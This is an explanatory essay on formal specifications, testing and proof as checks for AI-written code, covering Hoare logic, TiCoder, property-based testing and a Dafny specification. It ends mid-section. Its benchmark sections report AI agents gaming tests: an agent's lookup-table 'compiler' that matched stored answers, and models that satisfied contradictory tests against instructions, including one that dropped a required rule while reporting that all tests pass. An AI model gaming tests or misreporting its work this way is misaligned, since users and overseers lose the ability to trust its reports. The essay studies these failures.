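# Formal specifications as checkable targets for programs written by AI

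## What it means to check a program against a specification

A formal specification uses a logical language to state what a program must do. The language has exact meaning, so a machine can check the program against the specification. Most software has never had a formal specification. Programmers usually start from a description in ordinary prose and judge the result with tests, which are sample runs with known right answers. Formal specifications have drawn new interest since AI systems began to write programs, because they might serve as targets for code that no person has read closely.

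A specification, formal or not, is any statement of what a program must do, as opposed to how the program does it. Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) use sorting as their example in *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software*. "The system sorts a list of numbers in non-decreasing order" is a specification in prose. In their more formal version, for every possible input list, the output must be a rearrangement of the input, and each number after the first must be at least as large as the one before it. The ordering condition alone is not enough, because a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

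### A contract for three lines of code

A program is a series of commands that change the values in a computer's memory. The program below, from Hoare (1969), divides x by y using only addition and subtraction. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, the paper it comes from, gave the field its standard notation. All values are whole numbers from zero upwards, and the sign := stores the value on its right in the variable on its left.

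```
r := x;  q := 0
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;  q := q + 1
```

With x = 17 and y = 5, r starts at 17 and drops to 12, then 7, then 2. Because 2 is less than 5, the loop stops with a quotient q of 3 and a remainder r of 2.

A precondition is what must be true of the input before the program runs. Here it is y > 0, since nobody can divide by zero. A postcondition is what must be true of the result when the program ends. Here it has two parts: x = r + y × q, so that quotient and remainder add back up to the original number, and r < y, so that the remainder is smaller than the divisor. Programmers call the pair a contract, and they write it around the program C as a Hoare triple:

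{ y > 0 } C { x = r + y × q and r < y }

A Hoare triple has the form {P} C {Q}. It means that if P is true when the program C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true at the end. Hoare originally put the braces around the program instead; *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) gives the modern layout.

The words "if C finishes" matter because a Hoare triple does not guarantee termination. Hoare's triple for the division program had no precondition. With y = 0, each subtraction leaves r unchanged, so the loop never ends. The triple is still true, since the program never reaches a final state in which the postcondition could fail. Computer scientists call this partial correctness. Total correctness also requires a proof that the program ends, usually by finding a quantity that falls on every pass and cannot fall indefinitely. In the division program, r is such a quantity, but only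 if y > 0, because each pass subtracts y from it.

*Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (Dijkstra, 1975) includes termination in its definitions. A program's "weakest precondition" for a given postcondition is the necessary and sufficient condition on the starting state for the program to end with that postcondition true. For the division program and its contract, the weakest precondition is y > 0.

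An invariant is a condition that stays true throughout, and a loop invariant holds before and after every pass of a loop. The division loop has the invariant x = r + y × q. In the run above, 17 equals 17 + 5 × 0, then 12 + 5 × 1, then 7 + 5 × 2, then 2 + 5 × 3. Hoare's rule for loops turns this into a proof:

from { P and b } C { P }, conclude { P } while b do C { P and not b }

In words, if one pass of the loop preserves P whenever the loop's test b is true, then any number of passes preserves P, and b is false when the loop stops. Here, each pass replaces r with r − y and q with q + 1, so the invariant after a pass is x = (r − y) + y × (q + 1). This simplifies to x = r + y × q, which was already true before the pass. When the loop stops, y ≤ r is false, so r < y, and the postcondition follows. The argument uses no particular numbers, so it covers every permitted x and y.

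Invariants also apply to systems much larger than a loop. Lampson (2023) treats any computer system as a machine that moves from one state to the next, and bases the proof that the system is correct on a condition that is true in every state. For a booking system, one such condition might be that no two passengers hold the same seat.

### How a contract can be wrong

A specification is too weak if it accepts wrong behaviour. Read literally, the division contract above is too weak, because it allows a program to overwrite x. The program x := 0; q := 0; r := 0 satisfies it, since 0 = 0 + y × 0 and 0 < y. When Dijkstra specified a program for finding the larger of two numbers, he required the result "for fixed x and y", and a similar phrase in the division contract would rule out this program. A specification is too strong if it rejects correct behaviour. Adding r > 0 to the postcondition would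 reject the correct result for 10 divided by 5, which leaves no remainder.

A specification can also leave behaviour underdetermined, which means that two programs that act differently both satisfy everything the specifier stated. If the precondition is y > 0, one program may loop forever at y = 0 and another may stop with an error message, and both meet the contract. People sometimes leave behaviour open on purpose. Hoare chose axioms for arithmetic that fit machines that halt when a number grows too large, machines that stick at the maximum and machines that wrap round to zero, so his proof of the division program holds for all three.

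Software engineers have long distinguished verification from validation. Verification checks whether the program meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification is the one people wanted. In the 1980s, the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the difference as two questions, which teaching slides from UC Irvine word as "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation. For example, a shopkeeper who wants to know how many boxes of five will hold 17 eggs needs the answer 4. The division program gives a quotient of 3, which is wrong for the shopkeeper even if the program is proved to meet its contract. Brun and colleagues stress that a proof of correctness only shows that a program is correct with respect to its specification.

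### Three ways to check

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, distinguishes testing, run-time checks and proof by how many runs of the program each one covers.

Testing covers a finite number of inputs that somebody chose. A test of the division program might be "17 and 5 should give 3 and 2". A set of tests is therefore a partial specification. In fuzzing, a tool runs the program on many generated inputs and looks for crashes or broken rules. A postcondition is useful here because the tool can check a result against it even if nobody worked out the right answer beforehand.

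For run-time checking, the programmer writes the contract into the program as assertions, which are commands that evaluate a condition and raise an alarm if it is false. Each real run then checks the program against the contract. Lahiri notes that these checks slow the program down and detect an error only when it occurs. Detecting an error at that point may be tolerable in a payroll system but may be too late in an aircraft.

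A proof covers all the inputs that the precondition permits and doesn't require running the program, but it needs a fuller specification and more elaborate tools. Programmers can also combine these methods. They might first use the condition x = r + y × q to judge test results, then check it with an assertion in the running program, and later prove it as a theorem if the program is important enough.

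### What the proof tools do

A verifier, such as Dafny or Verus, tries to prove, mostly automatically, that a program meets its contract. Dafny is a programming language with contracts built in, and Verus adds them to the language Rust. The programmer supplies the contract and usually the loop invariants. The verifier uses these to work out a list of formulas that must all be true for the code to meet its contract. One formula for the division loop is that if x = r + y × q and y ≤ r, then x = (r − y) + y × (q + 1).

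The verifier then passes each formula to an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, using built-in rules for arithmetic, arrays and other common kinds of data. The verifier uses it to look for a counterexample, meaning values of x, y, r and q that make the "if" part true and the "then" part false. If the solver establishes that there are none, the formula holds. If it finds some, either the code has a bug or the programmer's invariant is missing something. The solver may also run out of time or stop without an answer, even when the code is correct, because no method can decide every formula that multiplies unknown whole numbers.

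In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, the user writes the proof, though the software can fill in routine stretches. A small part of the proof assistant, called the kernel, then checks that each step follows by the rules of its logic. The parts that help to find a proof can be large and even buggy, because the kernel rejects any wrong step they produce. Users of an SMT-based verifier have far less proof to write, but they normally have no such check and must trust the solver, which is a large program.

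Every proof that a program meets its specification relies on a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. It consists of the specification, the checker, the model of the machine and the stated assumptions. In 1969 Hoare acknowledged that his proofs held provided that the implementation of the programming language obeyed his axioms. He hoped that people would one day prove the compiler and the hardware correct too, leaving only the reliability of the electronics in doubt.

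### An old idea that stayed rare

Alan Turing presented the idea on 24 June 1949, in a paper called "Checking a large routine" at the inaugural conference of Cambridge's EDSAC computer, according to the Turing Digital Archive's *AMT/B/8*. He compared a program to a long addition, which is easier to check if the total of each column is written down. He proposed that programmers likewise write down assertions about the states the machine can reach, so that a checker can take them one at a time. His example computed factorials by repeated addition, and he supplied a quantity that decreases as the routine runs to show that it would stop. Filliâtre, in *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, has since written the routine out for Why3, a modern verifier. Robert Floyd arrived at much the same method independently. In 1967 he attached assertions to the arrows of a flowchart, worked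 out the implications that must link them, and suggested that a machine might prove these implications. Two years later Hoare applied the method to program text instead of flowcharts. Dijkstra then reversed the order of work and calculated the program from its postcondition. In a passage that UT Austin's *Words of wisdom* reproduces, he urged programmers to "let correctness proof and program grow hand in hand". To put the larger of x and y into m, for example, he asked under what condition the command m := x would achieve the goal. The algebra gave x ≥ y for that command and y ≥ x for m := y, and the program consists of these two commands, each guarded by its condition.

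In *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra (1972) expected virtually bug-free systems, at a few percent of the usual labour, well before the end of the 1970s. Hoare had more accurately predicted that proofs would not become widespread until much more powerful techniques arrived, and that they would not be easy even then. According to Leroy, the method reached working tools in the 1990s and 2000s.

Checking programs this way was difficult because people had to write the proofs. The rules are mechanical, but someone has to think of the loop invariant, a step Dijkstra called "invention". The proofs could also be long. Brun and colleagues give roughly 100,000 lines of proof for 42,000 lines of code in CompCert, a compiler with a full proof. They add that a complete formal specification is also demanding to write and often longer than the program. Given the work involved, most companies continued to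 rely on testing, which was probably sensible.

Models now write a great deal of new code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is the company's own count, and an AI laboratory is not a typical software firm. But Lahiri writes that in software development generally, AI systems produce code faster than people can review it, and many developers now accept it with little or no review. Review may not help much either, since Brun and colleagues cite research in which people given incorrect machine-written code often chose to use it.

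The other change is that models can now do the labour that kept proof rare, because they can write proofs as well as programs. The kernel that checks a proof applies the same rules whether a person or a model wrote it. In what researchers call vericoding, a language model receives a formal specification and writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it.

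## Finding what a written request and a test suite leave open

Vericoding starts from a formal specification, but people who want a program rarely have one. They usually have a sentence or two about what they want, and perhaps a few tests. Whoever turns these into a formal specification must first find out which decisions the request and tests settle and which they leave to the programmer or the model.

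### Ambiguity and silence

Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of whole numbers. Given [1,2,3,2,4], a program that keeps one copy of each number returns [1,2,3,4], while a program that removes every number occurring more than once returns [1,3,4]. Both programs fit the request. Most people probably mean the first, and Lahiri writes that a typical model produces a one-line program that follows that reading. This would suit someone cleaning up a mailing list so that each address gets one letter, but not a doorman who wants to admit only people whose ticket number nobody has copied.

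This request is ambiguous because its words have two meanings. A request with one clear meaning can still leave some cases unspecified. Suppose the user explains that the program should keep one copy of each repeated number. Keeping the first 2 in the list gives [1,2,3,4] and keeping the last gives [1,3,2,4], but the user hasn't mentioned order.

Suppose the user asks for the average of two whole numbers, a request hardly anybody would find ambiguous. If the answer must also be a whole number, the average of 3 and 4 could be either 3 or 4. Large numbers can also cause an error called overflow. Many programs store a whole number in 32 bits, which allows values only up to 2,147,483,647. If such a program averages 2,000,000,000 with itself by adding first, the total of 4,000,000,000 doesn't fit. On most machines it wraps round to −294,967,296, and halving that gives an average of −147,483,648.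 A program that averages a whole list must also handle the empty list, where dividing by the length means dividing by zero.

All these cases leave open what the program should do, but omissions are harder to notice than ambiguities. Two people who read a request differently will probably find out when they compare what they expected. If neither has thought about overflow, their expectations will match and the program will still be wrong.

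### Longer descriptions

A natural response is to write down more of the requirements. In spec-driven development, which GitHub's Spec Kit supports, a person and a model first write a file of requirements, and the model then writes code from it. For the duplicates program, the file might say to keep the first copy of each number, preserve the order and return an empty list when given one. The model then no longer has to make those three decisions. Lahiri accepts that such files make it easier to trace code back to a requirement, but he calls the requirements themselves "informal and uncheckable".

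A tool can't mechanically check a program against a written request, because English sentences have no exact meaning to compare it with. A developer can give the request and the code to a second model and ask whether they match, and this may well turn up real mistakes. But the second model also has to interpret the sentences, and if both models take "duplicates" in the same wrong sense, the review will miss the mistake. There is also no mechanical way to list the cases the request leaves out. A long request can even contradict itself, with "keep the original order" near the top and "return the list sorted" forty lines further down, and a model will still produce a program from it.

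Researchers at a September 2025 meeting at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, came to a similar view. They noted that informal, unstructured prompts are not ideal for developing and maintaining complex software, according to *Specification Engineering* by Chechik, Kang and colleagues. They also agreed that their own traditional methods would need rethinking to suit the loose, interactive way developers work with AI.

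Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed gave a talk at the seminar on what happens when a model also writes the requirements. He had given people and AI agents the same task, designing search-and-rescue drones. In his preliminary results, the agents produced well-formed documents but lost track of context and fixed details too early. He called their output "specifictions". A requirements file drafted by a model may therefore be full of unintended decisions that look just like the ones the user cares about.

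### Asking about the cases where programs disagree

An easier way to find some of the gaps is to have a model write several programs for the same request and see where their results differ. TiCoder, a system developed largely at Microsoft Research, works this way. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) described an early version, well before today's coding agents.

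TiCoder has the model write several candidate programs and several candidate tests, then runs every test on every program. It shows the user one of the tests, asks whether the program should behave that way, and discards the programs that don't match the answer. To choose which test to show, TiCoder counts how many programs pass each test and how many fail, and divides the smaller count by the larger. With five programs, a split of two against three scores 2/3, a split of one against four scores 1/4, and a test that all five pass scores 0. An even split is best because it eliminates about half the programs whichever way the user answers.

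For the duplicates request, a good question would be whether [1,2,3,2,4] should give [1,2,3,4]. Lahiri illustrates the method with a request for the elements that two lists share. The user rejects a test whose expected output for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] is [2,2]. This settles that the result should contain no repeats, which the request had left open.

The 2022 paper reported that TiCoder needed an average of 1.7 questions to reach a test matching the user's intent on one set of small Python problems, and 1.5 on another. One question was enough in 61% of cases on the first set and 73% on the second.

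Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, then tried the method on 15 programmers. The study's table lists six from industry and nine from academia, though Lahiri describes them as professional developers. Each participant did three short tasks, which involved finding the one correct program, added by the researchers, among wrong ones from GPT-3.5. In one task, the participant received all five programs. In another, the participant first judged two tests as right or wrong, and the system removed the programs that conflicted with the answers. Participants' judgements were correct 84% of the time with this help and 40% without it. They also reported less mental effort with it (28 points out of 100, against 45) and took no longer. Some of the gain came from having fewer programs to choose from, though random guessing among three or four would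 still be right only a quarter to a third of the time.

In the remaining task, participants had to supply the expected output of each test themselves. Their share of correct judgements was 64%, and the difference from 40% was not statistically significant. One problem asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. When participants saw the list [1,2,4,6] with the answer 0, they all correctly accepted it. When they had to fill in the answer, half of them wrote 3, even though they had the right description in front of them. A wrong answer makes TiCoder discard the correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip a question.

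The study was small, its programs were a few lines long, and GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the gain may not be exactly the same today. In a larger experiment without human participants, the method added about 46 percentage points, within five questions, to the share of problems for which a model's chosen program was correct. But a known correct program answered those questions, which is equivalent to having a user who never makes a mistake.

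TiCoder is also better at finding where a request is ambiguous than where it omits something, because it asks the user about inputs on which the candidate programs disagree. If all five candidates for the average add the numbers first and then halve the sum, they all overflow in the same way. Every test on large numbers then scores 0, and TiCoder never asks the user about the overflow.

### What a passing suite rules out

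The tests that a user approves in this way can stay with the program as a test suite. A test that requires the duplicates program to return [1,3,4] for [1,2,3,2,4] rules out the program that keeps one copy of each number, but not much else. If a program passes a suite, changing its output for an input outside the suite produces another program that passes. Because there is always another untested list, an unlimited number of wrong programs can pass. In *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra called testing a very effective way to show that bugs are present but a hopelessly inadequate way to show that they are absent.

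A coding agent has produced a program that is right on the tested inputs and wrong elsewhere. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build large programs, including a C compiler, and showed them only some of the tests. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table that matched each visible test program to its stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure discarded it because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

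Some programs can be tested on every input. A function of one 32-bit whole number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a machine that runs a billion tests a second can try them all in under five seconds. A function that averages two such numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, or about 18 billion billion, and the same machine would need about 585 years to test them. Adding a third number would multiply that time by about 4.3 billion.

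Testers therefore choose inputs that they expect to represent many others. If the division program from the previous section is right for 17 and 5, it is probably right for 18 and 5, because both runs go through the same commands. This reasoning is good for an ordinary program but fails for a lookup table. It is also generally weaker when nobody has read the code, because it depends on knowing that the program treats both inputs the same way.

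### Ten thousand random tests

Statistics offers a better answer than judgement alone. If someone draws the test inputs at random, a long run of passes is evidence about the inputs that nobody tried. Let p be the share of inputs on which the program fails. The chance that n random tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n passes, set this chance to 5%:

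(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n passes without a failure, we can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. If it were higher, n passes in a row would happen less than one time in twenty.

After 10,000 passes, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. The true rate may be zero, but the tests are also compatible with 300,000 failures in a billion uses. That rate may be acceptable for a program that suggests films. A tester would need three billion passes to lower the bound to one failure in a billion uses.

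The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose a tester runs the duplicates program on 10,000 lists of five numbers each, drawn uniformly at random from all 32-bit numbers. Five numbers form ten pairs, and each pair has a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching, so the chance that any of the 10,000 lists contains a duplicate is about one in 43,000. A program that keeps one copy, a program that removes every copied number and a program that returns its input unchanged would almost certainly give identical results on every list. The bound is correct for these random lists, but it doesn't help someone with a mailing list, which may well contain duplicates. A person picking examples by hand would think of testing a duplicate at once.

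By contrast, random testing would find the overflow in the average almost immediately, because the sum of two uniformly random 32-bit numbers doesn't fit in 32 bits about a quarter of the time. Someone who tries only small numbers, such as 3 and 5 or 10 and 20, will never find it.

The formula also requires fresh inputs, a condition that is easy to break when a model writes the program. If the model has seen the 10,000 tests and revised its program until they all passed, the passes are no longer a random sample of how the program behaves, as the 2,900-line compiler illustrates.

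### Suites that accept wrong programs

Real test suites have often been too weak to tell right programs from wrong ones. HumanEval, an OpenAI benchmark that researchers long used to compare models, has 164 hand-written programming problems. *Enhancing LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports an average of 7.7 tests per problem. In 2023, a project called EvalPlus expanded the benchmark into HumanEval+, which has 80 times as many tests. It generated the new inputs partly with a language model and partly by making small changes to existing inputs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), which describes the project, reported that the new tests exposed a significant amount of wrong code that had passed the old ones. The small number of tests had therefore inflated models' scores.

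In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues at the company Weco AI looked for the same weakness in large programs rather than short functions. They collected 30 tasks, ranging from a reader for a common data format to an operating system kernel. For each task, they wrote visible tests that exercise one feature at a time and hidden tests that combine the same features without adding any requirements. For a database, for example, the visible tests separately cover joining two tables, grouping the rows and filtering the groups. A hidden test does all three in a single query, as database users do in practice.

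The agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests in almost every case. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. The gap was wider for larger programs, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a join.

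Zhao and colleagues call this whole gap "reward hacking", a machine learning term for scoring well on a measure without achieving what it stands for. The term is rather harsh for most of what they found. They report that deliberate tricks like the lookup table were rare, and that the most common fault was features that worked individually but failed when combined, a mistake human programmers also make. The cause hardly matters to someone deciding whether to accept a program, because a perfect score on the visible suite looked the same in either case.

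Showing the agents more tests did not reliably narrow the gap. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. The hidden tests are also finite, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, so a program that passes them all may still be wrong.

### Suites that reject right programs

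A test suite can also be too strong. SWE-bench takes real bug reports from open-source Python projects and the tests that the projects' programmers wrote when they fixed the bugs. A model receives the report and the old code but not the tests, and its fix counts only if all the tests pass. Because the original benchmark contained unfair problems, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems, and in August 2024 released the 500 that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified.

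OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, all of which the model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors selected problems that were hard for models. Still, about 82 problems, or roughly one in six of the 500, had flawed tests even though three experts had already approved each one.

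Most of the flaws were of two kinds. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. For instance, a bug report for the code checker pylint asked for a program to use the type labels that programmers attach to their code. The tests loaded a function called get_annotation, which the report did not mention, so any fix that named this function differently or did without it failed before the tests checked its behaviour. In another 18.8%, the tests required behaviour that the description did not include. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had repaired three, so models fixed the described fault but failed on the other two.

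A model can pass such tests only by guessing or by having seen the answer in training. OpenAI found evidence of prior exposure, since every model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required an option named edit_only, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the release notes that introduced that option. A rising score on these problems may therefore reflect memorization more than programming ability.

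OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review led by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by five engineers per task found 249. OpenAI has an interest in finding broken tests, since they excuse failures by its own models, but it also reported tests that were too easy on those models. Depending on the review, between 4.1% and 9.4% of the tasks had tests that checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass.

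The two faults often have the same cause. As OpenAI points out, programmers write the tests in such projects to confirm a specific change, usually after a long discussion among the people involved. They have no reason to describe every acceptable solution. One test of the duplicates program can have both faults. If the user asked for one copy of each number and doesn't care about order, a test that requires [1,2,3,4] wrongly rejects [1,3,2,4]. The same test accepts a program that crashes on every list with more than five numbers.

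### When the tests contradict the description

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured whether a model's program follows the description or the tests when the two conflict. It used existing coding problems with tests altered to contradict the description, for example by changing the expected answer from 4 to 5. The model was instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if it found one that was wrong. Any program that passed the altered tests had therefore departed from the description.

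GPT-5, a leading model at the time of the experiment, passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. When two tests contradicted each other, the rate was 54%. On short, self-contained contest problems with one wrong expected answer, it was 2.9%. On contest problems with contradictory tests, the rate fell from 92% under a loose instruction to 1% under the strictest one. On the SWE-bench problems with contradictory tests, letting GPT-5 stop and ask for human help cut its rate from 54% to 9%, but the same change lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

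Those models are now out of date, and newer ones differ widely. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports a similar experiment on five models, with 120 attempts each. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never satisfied the contradictory test in 240 attempts, and reported the contradiction in 238 of them. The other three models satisfied it in 264 of 360 attempts, or 73%. The model clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27% of those 264 cases. In some of the remaining cases, GPT-5.6 dropped a rule that the description required and truthfully reported that "all five tests pass".

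These rates come from conflicts that researchers planted, so they don't show how often a model departs from the description in ordinary work. They do show that some models reliably follow the description over the tests when the two conflict and others do not, so a user who sees only the test results can't tell whether a passing program follows the description. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests from the model reduced the rate to nearly zero but also made the model worse at the unaltered problems, presumably because tests contain information that the description lacks.

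### General rules on generated inputs

Somebody has to supply the right answer for every ordinary test, so 10,000 random tests would take a lot of work. In property-based testing, the programmer instead writes a general rule that every result should obey, and a tool such as QuickCheck or Hypothesis generates inputs and checks each result against the rule. The rule is all or part of a postcondition, so the programmer is already writing something close to a formal specification. But the tool only samples the possible inputs, so the 3/n bound applies here too, under the same conditions.

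*The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how developers can tell a model what they want, recommends testing model-written code with generated inputs. It argues that if the developer and the model both forget a case, such as an empty list or an overflow, an ordinary test suite will pass even though the program is broken. Generated inputs may include the forgotten case.

The rule can still be too weak. The essay's test for a sorting program checks only that the output is in order. It omits the rearrangement condition from Brun and colleagues, so an empty list always passes. For the duplicates program, an obvious rule is that no number occurs twice in the result. Both [1,2,3,4] and [1,3,4] satisfy it, so testing the program on millions of generated lists would not reveal that the request has two readings. The programmer must notice the ambiguity and write a rule that resolves it, which is most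 of the work of writing a formal version.

The choice of generator deserves as much care as the rule. If a tester draws numbers between 0 and 9 instead of from the whole 32-bit range, most lists of five will contain a duplicate, but none will cause an overflow in the average. A sensible tester uses several generators and adds by hand the cases that have caused trouble before.

Fuzzing applies this idea on a large scale. A fuzzer often runs for days and frequently makes its inputs by randomly altering valid ones. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches, and keep the inputs that reach new parts so they can alter them further. People can fuzz a program that has no written specification if the only rule is that it must not crash. When a team replaces an old program, it can use the stronger rule that the new program should give the same output as the old one. Some of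 these rules can later become formal specifications.

A fuzzer that checks only for crashes would miss the incorrect average of −147,483,648, at least in a language where overflow raises no error, because the program still finishes and returns a number. If the fuzzer also checked that the average lies between the two inputs, it would catch the fault as soon as it tried two large numbers.

### Running the real system

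Tests also run the real system, which proofs do not. A proof is about a mathematical description of the program and the machine, and its result depends on the trusted base. A test runs the compiled program on an actual computer, with its real database and network, so it may reveal a compiler bug or a machine with less memory than the proof assumed.

*The Specification Spectrum* makes a related point about large applications. People may prove the central part of a system correct, but that part still has to exchange data with databases and with code that reads incoming files, which usually have not been proved correct. Suppose a proved program removes duplicates from a mailing list, and the database stores one customer's address twice, the second time with a space at the end. The program treats these as two different addresses, so the customer gets two letters even though the proof is sound.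 A trial run on last month's list would probably have revealed the problem, because somebody would have looked at the letters.

Tests can also measure speed and memory use, which contracts like the one for the division program do not cover. And they produce results that people without training in logic can judge. The doorman could not read a postcondition, but if he sees that the copied ticket number is still on the list, he knows the program does the wrong thing.

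## Writing a specification that covers every input

Suppose a doorman wants a list of only the ticket numbers that appear exactly once, so [1,2,3,2,4] must give [1,3,4]. A single test can record that example, but a specification must define the correct result for every possible list. A practical way to write one is to state a condition, look for a wrong result that satisfies it, and add another condition that rules out that result.

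### Four conditions for one short list

The first condition is that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input. For the input [1,2,3,2,4], this rejects the result [1,2,3,4], because 2 occurs twice in the input. But it accepts the empty list. A claim about every member of an empty list is vacuously true, because there is no member that could make it false. A program that always returned the empty list would therefore meet the specification.

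The reverse condition is that every number occurring exactly once in the input appears in the result. This rules out the empty list, which is missing 1, 3 and 4. Lahiri gives these two conditions, written as Python assertions, as the postcondition for this reading of the request. They serve his purpose, which is to distinguish it from the other reading, but they also accept [4,3,1], which is in the wrong order, and [1,1,3,4], which repeats 1 and would admit that ticket holder twice.

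A condition that no number appears twice in the result rules out [1,1,3,4]. Three numbers can be ordered in six ways, so six results remain, including [4,3,1].

A further condition fixes the order by requiring that any number that comes before another in the result also comes before it in the input. This leaves only [1,3,4]. For any input list, the conditions determine which numbers appear in the result, how often and in what order, so exactly one result is acceptable.

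The order condition makes the ban on repeats unnecessary. If 1 appeared twice in the result, the input would have to contain one 1 followed by another, but it contains only one 1. A writer may still prefer to keep the ban because a reader can understand it at a glance.

### The same conditions in Dafny

In Dafny, the finished specification looks like this:

```
method OnlyOnce(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
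  ensures forall x :: x in r ==> multiset(s)[x] == 1
  ensures forall x :: multiset(s)[x] == 1 ==> x in r
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] != r[j]
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==>
    exists k, m :: 0 <= k < m < |s| && s[k] == r[i] && s[m] == r[j]
```

The input is s, the result is r, and seq<int> means a list of whole numbers. Each "ensures" line states part of the postcondition. A "requires" line would state a precondition, but this specification has none because the program must handle every list. The expression multiset(s)[x] is the number of times x occurs in s. The length of r is |r|, and r[i] is the number at position i, counting from 0. The symbols == and != mean "equals" and "does not equal", && means "and", and ==> means "if the left side is true, so is the right".

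The words "forall" and "exists" are quantifiers. "forall x" means that the condition after the double colon must be true for every whole number x, and "exists k, m" means that at least one choice of k and m must make it true. The last condition therefore says that for any two positions i and j in the result, with i before j, the input must contain the same two numbers in the same order at some positions k and m. The part 0 <= i < j < |r| limits the claim to positions that exist in the result. If i is 50 and the result has three numbers, the left side of ==> is false, so the whole line is true for that i and places no requirement on the program.

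You can easily write an implication in one direction and forget the other. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification for the elements that two lists share. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but the empty list satisfied it until a correction replaced `==>` with `<==>`, which means "exactly when". The first two conditions for the doorman's list could likewise become one line, `forall x :: x in r <==> multiset(s)[x] == 1`.

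Quantifiers are also why a computer can't always run a formal specification as a test, since it can't try every whole number x. This doesn't matter for the doorman's list, because a test program only needs to look at numbers in s or r. In general, as *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) points out, specifications in Verus are logical conditions for the verifier, and a tool may have to translate them before it can run them.

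That translation can introduce mistakes. *AuXSpec* (2026) warns that a runnable checker has to stop at some limit if the specification covers an unlimited range, and may then accept a wrong output. Suppose a program must report whether x² = 61y² + 1 has a solution in positive whole numbers, and it wrongly reports that there is none. A checker that tries every x and y up to a million will accept that answer, because the smallest solution is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980.

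### Cases that the writer has to settle

*Escaping the Quicksand* (Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, 2026) argues that people can easily add a paragraph to a prose description without considering all its consequences, whereas the author of a rigorous specification must consider every case. For example, a first attempt to specify the whole-number average r of two whole numbers a and b might be 2 × r = a + b. No whole number r satisfies this when a is 3 and b is 4, so nobody can prove any program correct against it. The writer must choose a rounding rule, which the request for an average did not specify.

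Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod have seen such gaps in much larger systems. In the widely used compiler GCC, one stage treats the origin of a pointer (a number marking a place in memory) as important, while a later stage treats pointers as plain numbers, so the two stages follow conflicting rules about which shortcuts the compiler may take to speed up a program. The researchers blame the historical lack of a precise specification. They say that repairing such mismatches afterwards takes a lot of work or is even infeasible.

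### Proving a claim about every number

Absolute value is a good small example of how a proof covers every permitted input. The program removes the minus sign from a number:

```
if x < 0 then y := −x else y := x
```

Suppose that x and y are 32-bit numbers, that there is no precondition, and that the postcondition is y ≥ 0. To find out what needs proving, take each branch of the program and replace y in the postcondition with the value that the branch stores there. This gives two conditions, which must hold for every 32-bit x:

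if x ≥ 0, then x ≥ 0

if x < 0, then neg(x) ≥ 0

Here neg(x) is the result the machine produces when it negates x. The condition for x ≥ 0 is plainly true. The other condition depends on the range of 32-bit numbers, which run from −2^31 to 2^31 − 1, so there is one more negative number than positive ones. If x is any of the more than two billion values from −2^31 + 1 to −1, then −x lies between 1 and 2^31 − 1, so it is positive and fits in 32 bits.

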